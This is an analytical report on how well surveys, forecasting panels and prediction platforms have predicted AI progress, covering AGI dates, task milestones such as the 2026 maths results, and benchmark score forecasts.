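In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute for the first time repeated a question from the first wave. It asked how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10. Members divide 100% among the levels, so a person who gives 50% to level 7 and 50% to level 8 has an expected level of 7.5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*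 (2026) gives these averages for people who answered both times:

| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Two surveys of different people would have shown the small average rise but not the large individual moves in opposite directions that nearly cancelled out. Some of these moves are probably noise, because a person who divides 100% among several levels may well divide it differently on another day.

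The shift is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The gap between the two groups' average levels also fell from 0.36 to 0.17, mainly because the superforecasters moved towards the experts' original view.

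### A vote share reported as a probability

Another question in the first wave described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the slow scenario, it is a useful assistant. In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues stated that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

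But the survey had asked for predicted vote shares, not those chances. It asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A vote share and a probability can differ a lot. A candidate who is predicted to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through its consequences. The main text of the report described one question, a footnote described another, and the survey had asked a third. Suppose a member thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, the member thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and expects 80% of members to choose it. If it doesn't happen, those figures are 10% and 25%.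 The member's best answers, with these invented numbers, are all different:

| Question | Where it appeared | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Main text | Stated belief | 20% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | Footnote | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% | 26% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | Survey | 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 25% | 36% |

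The institute scored squared errors, which makes the last answer the best one. If it had scored the size of the error without squaring it, the best answer would have been 25%, the vote share in the more likely case. Few people are likely to work this out in the middle of a survey, especially since the question ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong version. We don't know how many others did, so we can't recover the panel's real probability of rapid progress from the answers.

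The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, so a direct question could not be scored, while votes can be counted. It also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings is supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted both points, but replied that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that this was the one many readers would quote. titotal's proposed solution, which seems right, is to ask for the probability directly and then ask a separate question about the vote that can be scored.

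Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that this may have influenced the answers. Members who expected less had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. The objection is weaker for software than it was in 2025. The slow scenario has AI handling about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and the best models can now finish some tasks that take a week.

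The institute has since asked experts what would follow if one of the scenarios came true. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, in which the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, the institute asked about benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. These answers show how much the experts think the pace of progress matters, even if nobody knows how likely each pace is.

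### The panel's dates for AGI

The eighth wave also asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

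Members gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. They then estimated when, assuming this happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance. The median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. If there is an 80% chance of that and, in that case, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the calculation multiplies the median answers to two separate questions.

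The range from 2039 to 2065 is also narrower than the panel's full spread. The institute normally reports the median answer for each quartile, which reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty but omits much of the disagreement between experts. If uncertainty about AGI dates is split evenly between the two, as in the first three waves, the full spread is about 1.4 times as wide, or roughly 37 years instead of 26.

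Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave nearly the same date, 2047, for machines that can do every task. LEAP's question is less demanding, since it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people, so LEAP's experts appear to expect slower progress. They may be a more cautious group, since fewer than a quarter of them are computer scientists. LEAP's date could also be later because a majority must agree that AGI has arrived, and some members may take years to accept that it has.

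Heads of AI companies have given much earlier dates. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that the panel's short-term forecasts had mostly been too slow. This is some reason to suspect that its AGI dates are also too late. The panel had no earlier answers to the AGI question for comparison, and the ninth and tenth waves did not repeat it.

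### Metaculus and its moving date

Anyone can join Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and change their forecast at any time. The platform combines the forecasts into a community date, giving more weight to recent ones. It has two long-running questions about AGI, both opened in 2020.

The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single system to reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to tell it from a person. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, average at least 90% on MMLU and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the programming test APPS. The easier question, about "weakly general" AI, requires a system to pass a simpler Turing test, answer a set of tricky pronoun questions, take the maths section of the SAT and play the Atari game *Montezuma's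 Revenge*.

These definitions are more concrete than LEAP's, but it is less clear that they capture what people mean by AGI. Apart from the model car, the tasks are fairly short. A system could pass them all and still be unable to do a job that requires weeks of work on one project.

In early 2020, the Metaculus community expected weakly general AI around 2050. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that this forecast had since moved to January 2026. In February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was still in 2026, with quartiles of 2025 and 2029. The median then moved later, to June 2028, and earlier again, to September 2027, in the second half of 2026.

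The date for the harder question has gone back and forth too:

| Source and time | Median date | Middle half of the forecast | Time until median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | January 2032 | 2027–2043 | 7 years |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | April 2030 | 2026–2038 | 5 years |
| Longterm Wiki, February 2026 | April 2033 | Not recorded | 7 years |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | February 2033 | 2029–2041 | 7 years |
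| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | November 2030 | 2028–2036 | 4 years |

The community date moved 21 months earlier in about two months, then moved three years later over the following year. By the second half of 2026, it was only 14 months earlier than in December 2024, although models had improved enormously. But the range covering the middle half of the forecast has narrowed from nearly 16 years to under nine.

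It is hard to tell from Metaculus whether a forecast shifted because people changed their minds or because different people took part. The harder question had 1,437 forecasters in December 2024 and about 1,900 by mid-2026, so nearly a quarter of the later group had joined in between. Others may have stopped updating, in which case their old forecasts count for less. LEAP's design avoids this problem, but its members answer only when the institute asks them.

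In June 2026, Metaculus's date for the harder question was 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' median. Forecasting skill is unlikely to explain much of this gap, because LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047. The definitions probably matter more, since passing a fixed list of tests is much easier than outperforming strong professionals in every office job. People who choose to forecast AGI on a public website may also expect it sooner than people an institute recruits. Separating these two effects would require asking the same people both questions.

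## Did the tasks named in researcher surveys fall earlier or later than predicted?

By early 2023, AI had managed about as many of the tasks named in the 2016 survey as researchers had predicted. It was ahead of the predictions in code and text but behind in games and robotics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open maths problem in about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

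### How the 2016 predictions held up

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do everything, and also when they could do each of 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to, even if no lab wants to.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked all 32 in February 2023 by looking for public evidence that an AI system had done each one. Because a lab gets a year to build its system, the check used the chances that respondents had given for early 2022:

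| Chance given in 2016 | Number of tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The answers implied that AI would do about nine tasks, and Rethink Priorities counted ten. The predictions had a Brier score of 0.21, which would have been worse if every date had been 1.5 times further away (0.26) or 1.5 times nearer (0.29). At that point, respondents were neither too optimistic nor too cautious overall.

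They were much less good at picking which tasks would come first. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which also comes to nine tasks, would have scored 0.22. (The check rounded most chances down, which by its own estimate made the respondents' score 5–10% worse.)

One likely reason is that 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years. That was the median for tasks as different as writing simple Python code, transcribing speech, assembling LEGO and outrunning the fastest people over five kilometres. Each question also had few answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the report on Baobao Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, breaks down some of the 2016 results. For LEGO, it lists 13 people, whose estimates of when the task would have a 50% chance of being achieved ranged from immediately to 60 years away. The middle half of them said 5 to 15 years.

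### Eleven tasks and their dates

The next table covers every task on the 2016 list that involved programming, writing, mathematics or a robot body. It also includes the two of the list's eight game tasks that respondents expected soonest, because those predictions have had the longest time to come true or fail. Each range runs from the median date for a 10% chance to the median date for a 90% chance.

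| Task | 50% date | 10%–90% range | Outcome | Source for outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2019–2036 | Early: done by February 2023 | Rethink Priorities |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2019–2026 | Roughly on time: done by February 2023 | Rethink Priorities |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2017–2021 | Roughly on time: done by February 2023 | Rethink Priorities |
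| Beat the best people at new *Angry Birds* levels | 2020 | 2018–2022 | Late: not done by February 2023 | Rethink Priorities |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2023 | 2018–2031 | Not done by February 2023, probably soon after | Rethink Priorities |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2026–2066 | Not done by February 2023, and not yet due | Rethink Priorities |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam maths contest | 2051 | 2031–2071 | Early, judging by results on much harder problems | Todd |
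| Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2026–2106 | Proofs early; choice of theorems unclear | Todd |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021 | 2018–2026 | Late: not done by February 2023 | Rethink Priorities |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2026 | 2021–2031 | Not done by February 2023, before it was due | Rethink Priorities |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | 2021–2036 | Not done by February 2023, before it was due | Rethink Priorities |

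The verdict on essays is the least reliable. It relied partly on a teacher who gave two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or less, and it came only weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. A current model would probably pass the same test.

These dates come from the fixed-probabilities format, in which respondents give years. In that format, 28 of the 32 tasks had a 50% date of 2026 or earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* combines both formats, which lowers the count to 20 and moves the date for the essay from 2023 to 2026 and the date for the bestseller from 2046 to 2049. A task can therefore look late in one format and on time in the other.

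### Games and physical tasks

Respondents gave eight tasks at least a 50% chance of being done by early 2022. Four of these were still undone a year later: folding laundry, playing *Angry Birds*, playing the strategy game *StarCraft*, and playing a set of Atari games that the system had to learn in 20 minutes.

The most embarrassing miss is *Angry Birds*, in which players knock down towers with a catapult. According to Grace (2017), respondents rated it the easiest task on the list, with a 90% chance of success within six or ten years, depending on the question format. *Atari early*, a check on the first few game predictions, mentions that the website of an annual *Angry Birds* contest between people and machines cited the survey as pressure to do better.

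We can't tell from the February 2023 check whether robots have since mastered LEGO or the five-kilometre race. Metaculus' harder AGI question, which includes assembling a model car, was still open in the second half of 2026. That doesn't prove that robots can't do the assembly, because the same system must also pass several other tests.

Researchers became less optimistic about automating several jobs that involve physical work. In 2016 they expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. Grace and colleagues found that respondents in both 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for all three, but an earlier date for replacing AI researchers. The 2023 survey added the task of installing the wiring in a new house, and respondents gave it one of the latest dates on the list.

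### Dates that moved into the future

Respondents to Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey expected AI to do many tasks sooner than the 2016 respondents had. But respondents to the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, and earlier dates for three.

That doesn't necessarily mean researchers had become more pessimistic. If people say "about ten years" in both 2016 and 2023, the predicted date moves from 2026 to 2033 even though the answer is the same. Round answers like this were common in 2016, and they would produce this kind of drift.

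ChatGPT's release reversed the drift for most tasks, but only slightly. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11. Grace and colleagues tested each change among respondents who gave years, after removing extreme answers. The average predicted time to a bestselling novel fell by 6.1 years, to the five-kilometre race by 3.5 and to human-level transcription by 2.7. The average for publishable theorems hardly changed. Only seven of the 32 changes were statistically significant at the 5% level, though chance alone would produce only one or two.

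Respondents also kept forecasting tasks that AI could arguably already do. The 2023 survey repeated every task from 2016, including the ten that Rethink Priorities had judged done eight months earlier, and the published dates for all ten were still in the future. These tasks included winning at poker, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering factual questions with the help of the web.

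The fitted curves start at zero on the day of the survey, so the combined 50% date always falls after the survey, even if most respondents think AI can already do the task. But the method doesn't explain dates that are years away. A reader who commented on the Rethink Priorities check pointed out that respondents in 2022 put several tasks about five years off, including some that ChatGPT could do within months and at least one that AI had clearly done already. The reader concluded that the 2016 group had probably just been lucky. Or respondents may have read the tasks more strictly than the people who later judged them. Either way, a 2023 date for one of these tasks is weak evidence of when AI first managed it.

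### The missed decades in mathematics

Respondents expected the mathematics tasks on the 2016 list to take the longest. They gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard contest for university students, by 2051, and of routinely finding and proving publishable theorems by 2066.

In 2023 AI Impacts added the harder-sounding task of solving one of a given list of long-standing unsolved problems without further human input. The question mentioned the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could either solve such a problem or produce publishable theorems. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054.

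LEAP's experts answered a similar question in August and September 2025. *Wave 2* (2025) reports their median estimates of the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If the chance rises evenly between 2030 and 2040, it reaches 50% around 2037. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

Individual experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 81%.

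The optimists often cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, who said in January 2025 that the company, working with mathematicians, was close to solving one of the Millennium problems. They also argued that maths suits AI because a program can check a proof. Sceptics replied that contest problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career and may need new concepts. Many of them thought current language models couldn't produce such concepts. Others started from the historical record of one solution in 25 years.

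The results in 2026 came quickly:

- **May:** An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had been open for 80 years, as Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* adds that human researchers adapted the core technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture.
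- **July:** AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when a system of polynomial equations can be run in reverse. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, describes the reaction.
- **August:** OpenAI announced ten more advances by its Astra model. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that they included solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions.
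- **September:** OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

The median forecast in December 2024 put the event about 29 years away, but it happened 21 months later. LEAP's experts came closer, though they answered nine months later and their question also counted AI that only assisted. They gave a 20% chance by 2030, for a Brier score of 0.64. Todd, who was on the panel, had given a 7% chance by December 2027. He explains that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. A few people did expect the result, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

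A forecast of 10% or 20% allows for one lucky solution, but so many other problems have been solved that luck is a poor explanation. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for one year was four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs, made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

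The sceptics correctly said that open problems differ from contest problems, but they misjudged how long AI would take to progress from contest problems to open ones. Survey respondents gave little warning of this. Their forecast for publishable theorems did not change between 2022 and 2023, even though their forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier.

### Deciding whether a task is done

Small differences in wording can change how we judge the maths forecasts. AI Impacts asked about solving one problem from a list of long-standing ones. If the conjecture resolved in May belongs on such a list, AI did the task four months before the Navier–Stokes solution. LEAP's question covered only the Millennium problems, but it counted solutions produced with substantial help from AI.

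The condition "without more input from humans" also matters. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof for the case with no outside force, having relied heavily on AI to produce it. Their proof fits LEAP's wording better than AI Impacts' because people and AI worked together.

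LEAP asked about solving a problem, not winning the prize, but some members gave low chances for 2027 and 2030 because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Under those rules, a solution from September 2026 can't win before late 2028.

The task of producing publishable theorems is harder to judge. The full task requires AI to come up with theorems as well as prove them, routinely and on its own. People had posed most of the problems solved in 2026, so the solutions are strong evidence that AI can find proofs but weak evidence that it can come up with the theorems.

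There are similar disputes about the easier tasks. The Python task was to write an algorithm such as quicksort, "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples, but quicksort appears many times in language models' training data. Rethink Priorities read the condition as a limit on what the model is given during the task and counted the task as done, though another researcher initially disagreed. The verdict on *StarCraft* changed from done to not done after readers pointed out that the AI had beaten professionals, but had beaten the best player only when he played under heavy restrictions.

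The verdict on a task about explaining a machine's moves in a game changed in the opposite direction, to achieved, after ChatGPT explained its own Scrabble moves and commented on an imagined Atari game. Respondents had given the task a low chance, so that one change worsened their Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. The verdict is generous, because a fluent account of an imagined game doesn't show that the model can explain why another system made a real move.

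Some survey questions set limits on cost or speed, and others don't. Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution, or up to 100 years of agent time. The solution still counts in full because the task question sets no price limit. HLMI, in contrast, requires machines to work more cheaply than people. The laundry task requires the speed of a shop worker, so a robot that folds shirts perfectly but slowly doesn't meet it.

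A task may also remain undone because no lab has tried hard to do it. Respondents predicted when a top lab could do a task, but outsiders can see only whether somebody has done it and told the public. A lab that put its best people on *Angry Birds* might have beaten the best players years ago, but few labs have much reason to do so. By contrast, a robot that folds clothes as fast as a person would be worth a lot of money, so the lack of one in early 2023 is much better evidence that the task was hard.

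## How well have forecasters predicted benchmark scores?

Forecasters have mostly predicted benchmark scores that were too low. In 2021, contestants' forecast for a maths test less than a year ahead was 38 points too low. In 2026, AI passed several of LEAP's forecasts months or years early. A group of AI enthusiasts did better, coming close on most of the scores they predicted for 2025. Test scores are harder to dispute than whether AI has found a publishable theorem, so these exercises give the clearest record of how well people predict AI progress. But they cover few tests, and scores on those tests tend to rise together.

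### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU, the 57-subject exam, and MATH, a set of competition math problems of which the best system could then solve 6.9%.

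| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the range that forecasters had given a 90% chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes Steinhardt, who placed them in "the far right tail" of the predictions.

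The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google announced the 50.3% score, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The best score before that was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier. This timing excuses the central estimate more than the range, because forecasters had seen few published attempts at the test and so had good reason to allow for a jump.

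Hypermind's forecasters also had weak incentives, with an average payout of about $20 per question, and its software limited how wide some forecasts could be. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, faced neither problem. Steinhardt had paid it about $2,500 for a forecast, and it gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026.

The contestants had predicted 52% on MATH for June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time. Barnett's (2021) *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*, a Metaculus question with 76 forecasters, recorded a result of 94.8% at the start of that year. The four-year forecast was at least 42.8 points too low, but most of that error came from missing one early jump, as the first-year forecast was already 38 points too low.

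Steinhardt joined the next round, publishing a full probability distribution in July 2022 for each test's score in June 2023. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH, slightly below his median, and 86.4% on MMLU, somewhat above his median, both well inside his range. The Metaculus community did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU badly. Their median forecast in mid-July was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods would probably give about 74%.

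Steinhardt had also listed the improvements he expected on MATH, such as better step-by-step reasoning and more training on maths. Most of them happened, though his main omission was that newer models would train on more text as well as being larger. Checking these expectations tests a forecaster's understanding better than checking the score alone, because a forecaster can get the right number for the wrong reasons. However, there were only two questions, and Steinhardt assessed his own forecasts.

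### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds. Most of the 172 questions won't have answers for years, but by mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

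| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given this almost four times the probability that the superforecasters had, but both groups forecast it poorly. On that question alone, the experts' Brier score would be 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95.

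Superforecasters may have been unaware of recent results. In the first stage of the tournament, which half of them had answered by about July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the same time. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning against underestimating progress. By the end, the experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%.

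*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that machine-learning researchers improved their calibration in the second year while superforecasters did not. But the evidence about researchers in the first year was Steinhardt's own surprise and conversations with colleagues, while the second-year evidence was formal forecasts by experts in the tournament. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the same people learned from their mistakes. The experts in the tournament may have done better because they put more effort into a written forecast, or because people who enter tournaments are better informed.

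The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

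In both fields, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts might reflect knowledge of the field or just the optimism of people who work on a technology, and four AI results aren't enough to tell which.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the rules do well on those. Predicting no change would have done very badly on MATH. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

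### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best results so far come from a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025 on five tests of skills useful for AI research (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Most of them found the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter.

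They were not typical of AI researchers. About 73% claimed some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results in January 2026:

| Benchmark | Best score shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
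| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real Python bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, though higher scores are possible. Human specialists given eight hours per task had a median score of 0.66, and the top tenth scored at least 1.22.

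The last column is a calibration check. Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and between 127 and 149 people did so for each benchmark. Averaged over the five, 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly the right share. (Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and corrected it later, so that row's last figure may be slightly out of date.)

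**The accuracy of the median FrontierMath forecast was partly luck.** Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that it said scored about 24% when the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that 138 people on the leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Pooling the two groups happened to give nearly the right answer, but a different mix of early and late answers would have given a much worse forecast.

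The announcement was also misleading in a smaller way. OpenAI had run the test itself, but the final result came from Epoch AI's testing, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%. Forecasters who measured progress from 24% therefore started from too high a base.

The median forecast for Cybench was 62%, which was 20 points too low. An outdated starting point could account for nearly half of that error. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The same progress along an S-curve from 45% would have given a forecast of 71%. Epoch AI found two further explanations in respondents' comments. Some had stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend, and others expected companies not to publish scores that suggested dangerous hacking skills.

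SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Respondents expected a high score because they thought that coding suits reasoning models, that companies compete on this test, and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is slightly puzzled by the result. Between them, models had solved 87% of the problems, though no single model had solved that many.

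Respondents did much worse on revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Here too the survey showed them an old figure, $4.7 billion, when the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth they predicted to the newer figure gives about $22 billion, which removes less than half of the error. Only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the actual figure. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

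AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a research group whose staff expect very fast progress, repeated the survey for 2026. It closed on 25 January and again covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. Final scoring has to wait until the year ends.

### LEAP's benchmark forecasts

LEAP, the monthly panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, has forecast scores on several programming and maths tests since mid-2025. AI has passed many of those scores well before the dates the panel gave.

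FrontierMath is the clearest case of forecasters underestimating progress. Only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, forecast scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd blames part of the error on thinking in percentage points, which are a poor measure of progress near either end of an S-curve. The rise from 2% in late 2024 to 41% at the end of 2025 is a distance of about 3.5 units on the curve. Another year at that rate would bring the score to 96%. By this measure the leap in 2026 was close to a continuation of the trend, even though a rise of more than 50 points looks like a sudden acceleration. (Todd also says that he had placed his forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since.)

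LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming whose problems change over time. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts, made in November and December 2025, of the best score on the benchmark's hardest section. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

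That result deserves some caution, because 33% meant solving five problems out of 15. A reader of the institute's post noted that the top four models had previously solved one problem each, but three different ones between them. A model that solves such problems a fifth of the time on average would get five or more out of 15 about once in six tries. The forecast also concerned the best score by any model, and taking the best of many runs favors lucky ones. But luck can't explain the forecast's error, because Todd puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%. That would correspond to eight problems out of 15, which the same model would manage only about once in 240 tries.

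The panel made a different kind of error on METR's 80% time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best measured horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two.

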